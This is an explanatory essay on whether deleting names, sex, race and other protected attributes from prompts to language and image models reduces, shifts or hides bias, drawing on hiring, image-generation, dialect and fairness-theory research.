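# Does removing protected attributes from generative prompts reduce bias or conceal it?

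## What is removed from a prompt, and what would count as less bias?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text or images from a written instruction, called a prompt. Employers use them to score job applicants, publishers use them to illustrate articles, and the public uses them to answer questions and draft letters. In each case, the output can vary with the race, sex or age of the people involved, and a common remedy is to remove that information from the prompt. An employer might delete the names from résumés, or an illustrator might ask for "a doctor" without specifying the doctor's sex. This is meant to keep the model from acting on that information, but it works for some prompts and not others, as two short cases show.

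*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) had language models assess job applications as a recruiter at a Japanese company. Each prompt named the company, the post and the candidate, included up to 2,000 characters of work history, and asked for scores from 1 to 10. The researchers sent the same work history under a typical man's name, such as Haruto Sato, and under a typical woman's name. Across 60 résumés, twelve pairs of names and five models, the version with the woman's name received an overall score about 0.16 points higher. When a filter replaced the name with a placeholder, that advantage nearly disappeared in the four models they could still test. The fifth, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

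The other is the image prompt "a person, photorealistic". In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent it and three near-synonyms to two commercial image generators, 400 times each per generator, for a total of 3,200 images. The prompts state no sex, race or age. A face detector found a face in every image, and a photorealistic face has a skin tone and an apparent age, so the generators had supplied details the prompts left open. Classification software labelled more than 96% of the faces white.

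### Judged, depicted, or typing the prompt

The attribute can belong to a person the model judges, as in the job application, a person it depicts, as in the image, or the user who writes the prompt. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness toward the user "first-person fairness" and distinguish it from the "third-person" fairness owed to people whom a system ranks for a loan, a sentence or a job. A chatbot can have access to a user's name even if the user has not typed it that day. For example, ChatGPT's memory feature stores names from earlier conversations, and at the time of the study the system had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats.

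The name at the top of a résumé belongs to the person being judged when an employer uploads the file, and to the user when an applicant asks for help with the wording. One request can also involve both a user and a person being judged, as in Eloundou and colleagues' example of a user called Lakisha who is writing a reference letter for Emily. If Lakisha removes Emily's name from the request, the chatbot may still have Lakisha's name stored.

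Deleting a protected attribute from a prompt has different effects depending on whether the model is judging a person or depicting one. A model can score an applicant without deciding whether the applicant is a man or a woman, so the outcome depends on how much the remaining text reveals. But if "woman" is deleted from a request for a portrait, the model still has to give the sitter an appearance, and it chooses one itself. Written fiction falls somewhere in between, since a story can leave a character's race unstated throughout, although English pronouns make it harder to do the same with sex.

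The user's case is closer to judging, because a model can answer most questions without any idea of who is asking, though many models will guess when told to. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models questions with no demographic information and told them to infer the asker's sex, race, class, location and education. For "What should I know before going on a cruise?" the output was female, white, urban, well-off and well educated. Several models named attributes for nearly every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Because the researchers asked for a guess, these results show how readily models will make one, but they are weaker evidence that such guesses shape ordinary answers.

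### What "removal" covers

A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for unjustified unequal treatment. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. People use "removing" such an attribute to mean operations that differ in who performs them and in what text reaches the model.

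The simplest kind of removal is omission, as when a user types "a nurse" without mentioning the nurse's sex. The result is a neutral prompt, which asks for or about a person without stating any protected attribute. Balestri's prompt "a person" is about as neutral as a prompt can get.

Redaction means deleting or masking identifying text, usually with software, before the prompt reaches the model. OpenAI released a model for this, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Hoffstedde and colleagues used it in their experiment, and it caught every Japanese name. It searches for eight categories of text, listed in Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter*: persons, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Race, sex and religion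 are not among them. OpenAI's model card illustrates the filter with a sentence that contains a man's name, street address and phone number and invites the reader to call "him". None of the eight categories covers that pronoun, and removing it would do little to protect privacy.

Some products hide the same details from people. The settings in Workday's *Masking Candidate Data* let companies that hire through its VNDLY software hide names, e-mail addresses, physical addresses and residential statuses from the staff who handle applications, in the hope of reducing unintentional bias. Other methods substitute a neutral word. *SANER* (2024), a technique for reducing bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, changes the caption "A woman is eating salad" to "A person is eating salad". This kind of neutralisation handles one attribute at a time, so when the target is age, "a young woman"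 becomes "a woman" and her sex stays in the text.

A developer can also remove details from a prompt after the user submits it. When OpenAI connected its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, ChatGPT rewrote the user's request before passing it on. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this prompt rewriting removed the names of public figures and specified attributes of people that the user had left open. ChatGPT's instructions, published by The Decoder in *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, were to "silently modify" descriptions that named specific people and to specify gender and race where bias had traditionally been an issue, so a single rewrite could make both changes.

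Telling a model to ignore an attribute does not remove it from the prompt. Hoffstedde and colleagues told models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender". This left the name in the prompt and added a mention of gender, and the women's advantage barely changed.

### What stays behind

The name that the filter deleted was not a protected attribute. The hiring prompt didn't state the candidate's sex, but it could be guessed from the name. Information that allows such a guess is called a proxy. A single fact, such as a name, can be a proxy, and so can a combination of facts. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of the many small facts in a browsing history. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, adds ZIP codes, surnames and occupations in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), and mentions that the length of a credit history can stand in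 for age. Sharma measures a feature's "proxy capacity", or how well the protected attribute can be recreated from it.

By that measure, some proxies are stronger than others, and deleting the strongest may leave enough of the rest to reveal the attribute. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés without names, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that hinted at ethnicity and sex. Language models identified the candidate's sex with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.91 and 0.98. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical hints, so an ordinary résumé probably reveals less. Even so, proxies are the standard objection to fairness through unawareness, the rule that a decision is fair if the protected attribute is not among its explicit inputs.

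If the prompt contains no proxy either, the output reflects the model's default, which is the distribution of people it produces or assumes when the prompt leaves the attribute open. One picture of a white man is very little evidence of that distribution, so Balestri repeated each prompt 400 times.

### Who gets the job, and who is in the picture

Whether removing a protected attribute makes anything fairer depends on which inequality one has in mind. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates allocational harm, the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services, from representational harm, the negative, stereotypical or otherwise unfair portrayal of people on the basis of their identity. A hiring model that passes over qualified women causes allocational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives search engines that return more images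 of men than of women for "doctor" as an example of representational harm. Such results can affect what people believe about who becomes a doctor, and through those beliefs a group's standing in society, even though nobody loses a job because of one search.

The two inequalities need different standards. If applicants are equally qualified, equal shortlisting rates are a natural standard, and US lenders already use a similar one. Sharma distinguishes disparate impact, a difference between groups in the rate of adverse outcomes, from disparate treatment, the use of demographic information or proxies for it in reaching a decision. Deleting an attribute bears directly on disparate treatment but leaves open whether disparate impact remains.

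Images have no equally obvious standard. Women could make up half the surgeons in a set of images, or their share could match the profession's in a particular country. OpenAI acknowledged that the more diverse mix it chose for DALL·E 3 might not match the makeup of any specific culture. Calling an image prompt "less biased" therefore means little unless the person making the claim specifies the target distribution.

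### The swap test

Auditors usually look for bias by changing only the attribute or the name in a prompt and checking whether the output changes. This is the swap test, and the idea is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on fictitious applications they had submitted for thousands of jobs. Applications under white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg had a callback rate 50% higher than those under distinctly black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) puts the requirement for language models in formal terms. For any two groups *d* and *d′*, it amounts to

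P(output | prompt with *d*) ≈ P(output | prompt with *d′*).

The condition concerns probabilities because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Eloundou and colleagues discuss a request about "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes answered with education projects and sometimes with engineering projects. Suppose each answer comes up half the time, whatever the user's name. If we randomly pair an answer given to a woman with one given to a man, a quarter of the pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, which looks like stereotyping, and another quarter will have the reverse. Subtracting one rate from the other gives zero, which is correct because the name has no effect on the answers.

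Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that once the filter has replaced the name in the hiring prompts, the man's and woman's versions are identical, so any remaining difference in score is noise. The name-swapping test will therefore show no bias on average, whatever the model would do with the résumés of real men and women, who differ in more than their names. Because the experiment compared identical careers, it is good evidence that the name carried the bias the researchers had measured, but it could not have detected bias from other sources. Eloundou and colleagues note that even when names are left in, swapping them misses differences in how groups write and what they write about.

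A neutral prompt contains no protected attribute to swap, so an auditor has to run it many times and count how often each group appears in the outputs. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* has a separate condition for this case, which is that a model given a cue such as "doctor" or "nurse" should not systematically favour one group when it predicts who the person is.

### Reduced, shifted, concealed

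Removing a protected attribute reduces bias if unequal outcomes shrink, shifts it if they arise through proxies or defaults instead, and conceals it if they persist but the usual test cannot detect them. One removal can do more than one of these. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply for a job, and a model given their names shortlists 50 men and 30 women. The group gap, the difference in outcome rates between real groups, is 20 percentage points. When the employer deletes the names, the model shortlists 46 men and 34 women. The gap has fallen to 12 points, so the deletion has reduced the bias. Names cannot explain the remaining gap. If the model's scores now depend more on hobbies and club memberships, part of the bias has shifted to proxies. The remaining gap is also concealed, because an auditor who swaps the names will find no difference once the same filter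 deletes them.

To find them, someone must keep a record of each applicant's sex apart from the prompt, and many organisations have none. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which requires creditors to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Sharma reports that lenders often estimate the missing attribute from surnames and where applicants live. The audit then depends on the same proxies that a careful redactor would have deleted.

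Removing protected attributes from image prompts can make bias worse. For example, a publisher might order 100 images of "a surgeon" instead of 50 of "a female surgeon" and 50 of "a male surgeon", believing it fairer not to mention sex. If the model's default is 90 men in every 100 images, the share of women would fall from half to about 10%. The imbalance would come from the model's default, so it would not be visible in the prompt.

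## Why does leaving an attribute out not make a decision fair?

Researchers were arguing about deletion well before anyone pasted a résumé into a chatbot. The programs they had in mind work from tables, with a row for each loan applicant or defendant and a column for each fact. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* all the other columns, and *Ŷ* the program's prediction about a person. Fairness through unawareness requires the prediction to be a function of the other columns alone:

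*Ŷ* = *f*(*X*).

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses a term from legal scholarship, "anti-classification", for the requirement that decisions not depend on protected attributes. Two people whose other attributes are the same must get the same decision, whatever their race or sex. The rule applies to prompts if we treat the text left after redaction as those other attributes. An employer who removes every mention of sex from a résumé and sends the rest to a language model has then met the requirement, however the model scores the résumé.

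The rule is weak because it places no limit on *f*. Until the 1960s, officials in the United States used literacy tests to keep African Americans from voting, though the tests did not have to mention race. Lenders need only an address to practise redlining, which means refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or not white.

### Redundant encoding

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) treats redlining as one case of a more general problem, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with a roughly equivalent one. This is possible because other data also encode membership. For example, deleting the fields on a man's Facebook profile for his sex and the sex he is interested in almost certainly fails to hide that he is gay, since his male friends' stated preferences help to predict his own. The paper adds that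 such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised them. With a table, someone could at least check what each column reveals.

By 2016 the objection was familiar enough that Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed leaving out the protected attribute in a single sentence of their introduction. They called it ineffective because of redundant encodings, meaning that other features can predict the attribute. They instead proposed a test of outcomes, in which each group should have the same chance of getting a loan among people who would repay it.

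Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use algebra to show how omitting an attribute can fail to make a decision fair. Suppose the other columns, *X*, determine the attribute, *A*, exactly, so that *A* = *g*(*X*) for some function *g*. Any rule *f*(*X*, *A*) that deliberately treats men and women differently then makes the same decisions as *f*(*X*, *g*(*X*)), which uses only *X*. The second rule satisfies unawareness but discriminates exactly as much as the first. Lipton and colleagues concede that an exact encoding is unlikely, but partial encoding is common.

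Partial encoding can also get close to exact, because weak cues multiply. Imagine two equally common groups and three cues, each of which appears in 30% of the people in group 1 and 10% of the people in group 2. Suppose too that within each group the cues are independent, so having one makes a person no likelier to have another. Now take 1,000 people from each group. A single given cue picks out 300 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2, so a person who has it belongs to group 1 with a probability of 75%. Two cues together pick out 90 people and 10, which gives 90%. All three pick out 27 people and 1. In terms of odds, the calculation is

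1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27,

where the 1 stands for groups of equal size and each 3 is the factor by which a cue is likelier in group 1. Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or about 96%. Each cue on its own would look harmless to a person deciding what to redact.

The example overstates, in some respects, how well proxies reveal a person's group. Real cues overlap. A women's rugby club, its summer tour and its newsletter amount to little more than one fact, so together they leave the odds near 3 to 1. Group size also matters. If group 1 makes up only a tenth of the applicants, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the example's three cues raise them to 3 to 1, or 75%. Only 28 of the 2,000 people show all three cues. But a résumé or a letter contains far more than three cues, and missing cues are informative too, since a person with none of the three has a probability of about 68% of belonging to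 group 2.

A program can also produce a gap between groups without using or estimating anyone's group. If it subtracts one point for each cue, the average member of group 1 loses 0.9 points and the average member of group 2 loses 0.3.

### Counterfactual fairness

If blindness to *A* isn't enough, one needs some other account of what it would mean for a decision not to depend on race. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offered one. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To make this precise they use a causal model, which is a set of equations that derive each observed fact from its causes. Some of the causes are background factors, *U*, that lie outside the influence of anything observed. The test has three steps. Infer *U* from the facts about the person. Set *A* to another value. Then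 recompute every fact in *X* that depends on *A*, and run the predictor on the result. If *Ŷₐ* stands for the prediction with *A* set to *a*, the predictor is counterfactually fair when

P(*Ŷₐ* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷₐ′* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every outcome *y* and every other value *a′* that the attribute could take.

It is easy to forget to recompute *X* when paraphrasing counterfactual fairness. Wang and colleagues illustrate the definition with a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while all other attributes stay constant. Every blind rule passes that test automatically, since *f*(*X*) can't change if *X* doesn't. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not depend on *A*. If a particular woman had been a man, she might have played other sports, taken different jobs and had no gap in her employment record, and a blind rule can respond to any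 of these differences. The swap test also differs from counterfactual fairness because it doesn't recompute everything that depends on *A*. Kusner and colleagues describe randomising names on job applications as an intervention on only one aspect of race, how other people perceive it.

"Counterfactual Fairness" illustrates its definition of fairness with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and are more likely to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets premiums by the colour of the car will overcharge members of that race, even if it doesn't record race.

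Suppose a driver's taste for red is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of a racial group and 0 for everyone else, and *U* is aggressiveness, which is unrelated to *A* and has a variance of 1. Accident costs equal *U*, and half of all drivers belong to the group. The best straight-line prediction of costs from *X* alone has a slope of 0.8, because the covariance of *X* with costs is 1 and the variance of *X* is 1.25. Group members' *X* is 1 higher on average, so the insurer charges them 0.8 more than other drivers with the same accident costs. This surcharge exists only because the prediction leaves out race. If the insurer also has *A*, it can compute *X* − *A*, which equals *U*, and the surcharge disappears.

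Kusner and colleagues applied counterfactual fairness to survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from admission-test scores and earlier grades. A model that also used race and sex had the smallest root-mean-square error, 0.873, compared with 0.894 for a model without them and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. To test fairness, they assumed that race, sex and a hidden "knowledge" variable all influence the scores, and generated the scores each student would have had with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model without race and sex, though by less than those of the model that used them. Changing sex had little effect on either model's predictions, because sex only weakly influenced test scores and grades in these data. Leaving out both attributes was therefore nearly enough for fairness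 by sex, but not by race.

These results depend on the assumed equations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations generally cannot be falsified, even with experimental data. This seriously limits the definition's usefulness in audits.

### When the omission causes the error

The red-car case is artificial, but COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, has a similar defect. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and its general score does not take sex into account. In many jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 had reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point gap persisted across the whole range.

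Suppose a judge detains every defendant with a risk score of 7 or more. The jail will then hold women who are no more dangerous than men the judge has released. This harm can occur without any proxy for sex, because a prior conviction is weaker evidence of risk for a woman than for a man, and a single formula has to give it the same weight for both. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a rule that took sex into account could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason. Anecdotal reports suggest that some judges discount women's scores themselves.

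Removing a protected attribute from a prompt can remove information needed for the right answer. Doctors usually regard a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre as normal for a woman and as mild anaemia for a man. If a patient asks a chatbot about that result without giving their sex, the chatbot must ask for it, cover both cases or assume one.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's case for including a protected attribute holds only where the outcome data are reasonably accurate. Police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor ones such as drug use. A model that used race to predict arrests would treat those differences in policing as differences in risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting outcomes less open to this problem, such as arrests for violent offences. The data may be accurate enough for violent reoffending by men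 and women, but this is much more doubtful for, say, past promotions in a firm that rarely promoted women.

Critics of unawareness also disagree about what should replace it. For Corbett-Davies and Goel, a fair system estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and treats people with similar risks alike. A risk score that is lower for a woman because she is a woman can meet that standard, but it is unfair by Kusner and colleagues' definition because it would have been higher if she were a man. Dwork and colleagues say similar people should be treated similarly, but they leave society or a regulator to decide who is similar, so a woman and a man with identical records might or might not count as similar.

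### Closing the gap blindfold

A company that removes an attribute and still finds a gap between groups may try to close the gap without restoring the attribute. Lipton and colleagues studied methods that use the attribute to train a model but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Designers use these methods where the law seems to bar the attribute as an input. The model then has to favour the disadvantaged group through proxies.

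In a job market simulated by Lipton and colleagues, employers hired purely on experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11, so employers hired far more men. Women also had longer hair on average, which played no part in hiring. A gender-blind method trained to equalise the hiring rates nearly succeeded by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, while some long-haired men with little experience gained them.

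Their general theorem assumes that a fixed share of each group will receive a favourable decision. The most accurate way to fill those places is to choose the people likeliest to be qualified within each group, which amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group. A rule that ignores group membership but reaches the same shares can at best match this accuracy, and it is less accurate whenever it selects different people. It usually will, because it cannot favour women directly and has to favour people whose records resemble women's.

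Lipton and colleagues also ran a test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. A standard model trained on the altered data admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind correction raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% with a loss of accuracy of less than one percentage point. The blind method also rejected 43 applicants whom the standard model would have admitted, including five women whose other details resembled those of male applicants. The remaining columns predicted sex only a little better than chance, which was too weak for the method to help women efficiently but enough to make it reject those five.

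Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) use similar reasoning in *Algorithmic Fairness* to argue that concern for equity should affect policy, not prediction. They recommend predicting as accurately as possible, including race if it helps, and then adjusting the cut-offs for equity. In their college admissions example, including race could improve both efficiency and equity. This is a stronger objection to leaving race out than the usual one that fairness reduces accuracy.

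### The case for blindness

Unawareness still has some merit, and its critics grant part of this. The first discriminatory practice Dwork and colleagues list is the blatant kind, in which someone checks whether a person belongs to a group and gives members a worse outcome. Deleting the attribute blocks that. The hiring experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues shows that language models can have this kind of bias and that deletion can counteract it. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that an attribute with no predictive value can be left out without loss.

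There is also a moral argument for leaving sex out. When a man receives a higher risk score than a woman with the same record, the difference reflects the conduct of other men, which he can't change. The score's accuracy on average is little comfort to him. A defendant named Loomis made roughly this complaint about Wisconsin's use of sex in sentencing, on due process grounds. The state's supreme court rejected it in 2016, holding that the practice promoted accuracy and so served defendants too. Someone who believes the state owes each person a judgment that doesn't depend on sex could reply that the court's reasoning didn't address that complaint. Lipton and colleagues themselves acknowledge that treating groups differently can correct for past discrimination in some settings and be discrimination in others.

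Unawareness is also easy to check, because an auditor needs only the list of inputs or a copy of the prompt. Every rival definition requires more. Equal opportunity requires records of outcomes and group membership, and counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that nobody can fully test. Dwork and colleagues' approach requires a measure of how similar any two people are, and they say that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among their hardest problems. A company under pressure to show that it has done something will find unawareness by far the easiest to demonstrate.

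The argument that leaving out a protected attribute makes decisions less accurate is weaker for language models than for the tools it was originally about, such as COMPAS-style scores and admissions models. Those tools are fitted to outcomes, so if sex helps to predict reoffending, the fitting process can estimate by how much. An employer who asks a chatbot to rate a candidate from 1 to 10 has not fitted it to any outcomes. The chatbot's response to the word "woman" reflects whatever its training text and later tuning happened to produce, and there is no reason to expect that response to be a well-calibrated correction. In the medical example, the relevant fact about sex is in the textbooks, and a model probably applies it properly, but an employer has much less reason to think that including sex will make a job rating more accurate.

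For prompts, the stronger objection to deleting protected attributes is redundant encoding, meaning that the remaining text can still reveal them. How much this matters depends on how much ordinary writing reveals about those attributes.

### How much ordinary text gives away

A table contains only the columns someone chose, while free text also includes its author's vocabulary, grammar, spelling and choice of subject. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that nearly every commonly used column is at least partly correlated with group membership, and that some of these, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision. Separating legitimate grounds from signs of group membership is even harder in prose, because the words that describe a person's qualifications can also reveal their background.

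The best-known demonstration is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and their translations into standard American English. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various words as a continuation. The paired texts meant the same thing, and no prompt mentioned race. A second set, with 2,000 tweets in each dialect, was unpaired because speakers of different dialects also write about different things.

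The study covered twelve versions of five models, the latest a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its figures are out of date. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over a life sentence in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are constructed, and no court decides cases on a tweet alone, but the experiment isolates the effect of dialect. They also tested Appalachian English and text with errors added, and concluded that a general aversion to non-standard writing could not adequately explain the result.

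In the same study, when prompts named African Americans, the newer models produced adjectives that were more favourable than those in any survey of American attitudes that the researchers could find. The adjectives for speakers of the dialect were less favourable than those that Americans chose for African Americans in the 1930s. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. When only the dialect indicated the group, the figures were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. An auditor who tested only prompts that named races would have recorded a large improvement. Larger models also showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group and more when only the dialect indicated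 it.

Cues less conspicuous than dialect may also matter. In *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features*, Staufer varied the wording of job-related prompts thousands of times and found in initial results that tone, spelling errors and local references changed the jobs that language models recommended. Staufer proposes detecting such signals and paraphrasing them away. Paraphrasing can remove a dialect, as translating the tweets did, but it also replaces the applicant's own words, which is a significant change to a cover letter.

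A person who reads a redacted document may wrongly conclude that it no longer reveals the protected attribute. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit indicators of race from hospital patients' clinical notes and trained models to predict the patients' self-reported race. The models could still predict race from the redacted notes, but human experts could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes to recommend treatment still reproduced existing racial disparities in care. These models were trained for their tasks, so the results show that the notes still contained information about race, but a general-purpose chatbot might not pick up the same patterns unprompted.

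Chatbots can infer a good deal about a writer without special training. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, got the detail right on its first guess about 85% of the time and within three guesses about 95%. In one of their examples, a comment mentions waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne, but contains no place name for a filter to delete. The researchers also tested anonymising software on the text and found it ineffective as protection. They had labelled the profiles by hand, so the accuracy figures cover details that a patient human reader could also work out, and a random Reddit user probably reveals less. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so this ability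 is unlikely to have declined.

A model can infer an attribute without using it, but the two can also occur together. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research in which language models inferred users' demographics from stereotypical cues in a conversation, encoded them internally, and gave different responses as a result, although the users had not disclosed them. In the paper's own experiments, models predicted how helpful users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange would find other users' answers. To reduce gaps between groups of authors, the researchers erased patterns in a model's internal representation of a post that varied with the author's "About me" text. In many settings, this worked as well as or better than erasing patterns tied to explicit labels for gender, country or reputation, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.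 The gender labels were themselves proxies, because they came from users' display names.

Shao and colleagues examined one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, on posts about mathematics. They found that the link between posts and self-descriptions was spread over many separate patterns whose contributions declined gradually, and no small set accounted for most of it. They take this to mean that information about users is distributed through the representation. If they are right, someone redacting a document phrase by phrase will find it hard to tell when to stop.

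## Does deleting names and other identifiers change how a model judges people?

The simplest redaction is to delete only the name. Two experiments from 2026 tested language models that assessed job applicants, and their results seem at first to conflict. In the Japanese hiring experiment, deleting the name removed nearly all of the measured bias. In an experiment set in Singapore, models still ranked ethnic groups in a fairly consistent order when the résumés contained no names.

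### A name as the only difference

Hoffstedde and colleagues took 60 résumés from a public collection of real, anonymous ones from the United States, half from finance and half from healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote them as *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese résumé, which has fixed sections and a formal, modest tone. The researchers submitted each one for a high-status job (finance manager or doctor) and a lower-status one (secretary or nurse). They tested each application with 24 names, five models and three conditions (the name visible, the name visible with an instruction to disregard it, and the name deleted), for a total of 43,200 requests.

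Every candidate had the surname Sato, the most common in Japan, so only the given name indicated sex. The researchers took given names from a list of children born between 2008 and 2022, choosing those whose last sound and last written character together mark them strongly as male or female. Some of these names sound young for a finance manager, but this is true for both men and women. More ambiguous names would presumably have had a smaller effect.

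The scores were whole numbers, so the women's average advantage of 0.16 points is equivalent to the woman winning by one point in about one comparison in six and tying in the rest. GPT-4o favoured women most, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was weaker in DeepSeek-V3, and in Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to distinguish from chance. Women had the advantage for all four jobs and in a separate score for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, so the models were not simply copying local practice.

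To estimate how much of this gain came from the name, the researchers pooled the answers with and without names. A woman gained 0.139 points when the prompt included the name, and deleting the name removed 0.135 of those points. The 0.139 figure is lower than 0.16 probably because this analysis leaves out GPT-4o, the model with the largest effect.

The 0.004 points that remain are noise. Identical prompts received different scores in 17% of pairs, even though the researchers had set the models to be as predictable as possible, so chance could matter more than sex for any one applicant. But random differences average out across thousands of applications, whereas the names shifted average scores in a consistent direction.

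### Refusals and missed names

The placeholder seems to have caused the refusals that kept GPT-4o out of the deletion results. It labelled the missing name as a private person, and Hoffstedde and colleagues think this clashed with the model's safety filter. GPT-4o had the most bias to remove, but they excluded it altogether instead of using the answers it gave, because refusing some kinds of résumé more than others would skew the sample. For an employer, the more immediate problem would be that four in ten applicants had no score.

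GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. A plainer substitute, such as "Candidate 17", might also avoid the refusals, though the researchers did not test one. They advise organisations to check for this kind of reaction before using a filter in recruitment.

Filters can also miss names. The filter in the Japanese experiment caught them all, but each name was on its own labelled line of the prompt. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) reports an audit of a CV-sorting tool already in use, which deletes identifiers from CVs before scoring them. Across 300 test CVs, the tool removed every e-mail address, 87.9% of phone numbers and 96.6% of surnames. The surname figure was that high only because the auditors had found and fixed a bug that made the tool miss names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace".

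The missed names probably did little harm in that tool. When the auditors swapped the name at the top of a CV, its score moved by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as when they changed the phone number. At most one CV moved in or out of the top priority group. Masking affiliations, which the tool leaves in on purpose, had about twice that effect, and the auditors expect a larger effect with real institutions than with the invented ones in their test. How much an employer gains by deleting names depends on how much they affect its model's scores.

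### Résumés that never had a name

Tan and colleagues tested résumés that contained no names. They collected 100 advertisements from Singaporean job sites and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a plausible résumé for each, with a few minor weaknesses so that an added detail could still help. They then added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. A Malay candidate might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque. Hobbies included building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. Each job had five variants for each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, plus one version without the section, for a total of 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all.

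The 18 models identified the candidates' ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997. To find out which details revealed it, the researchers removed them one kind at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash after each step. Its score for ethnicity stayed around 0.97 or higher even when only the languages were left, then fell to 0.130 when those were removed too. A model that named the same group every time would score 0.10. The score for sex depended more on other details. It was 0.980 with everything in place, 0.861 without hobbies, 0.774 without hobbies or volunteering, and 0.474 with languages alone.

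The experiment shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that deleting the languages line alone would hide it. Languages were always removed last, so the score of 0.130 is for a résumé with no clues left. What the other details would reveal without languages remains unknown.

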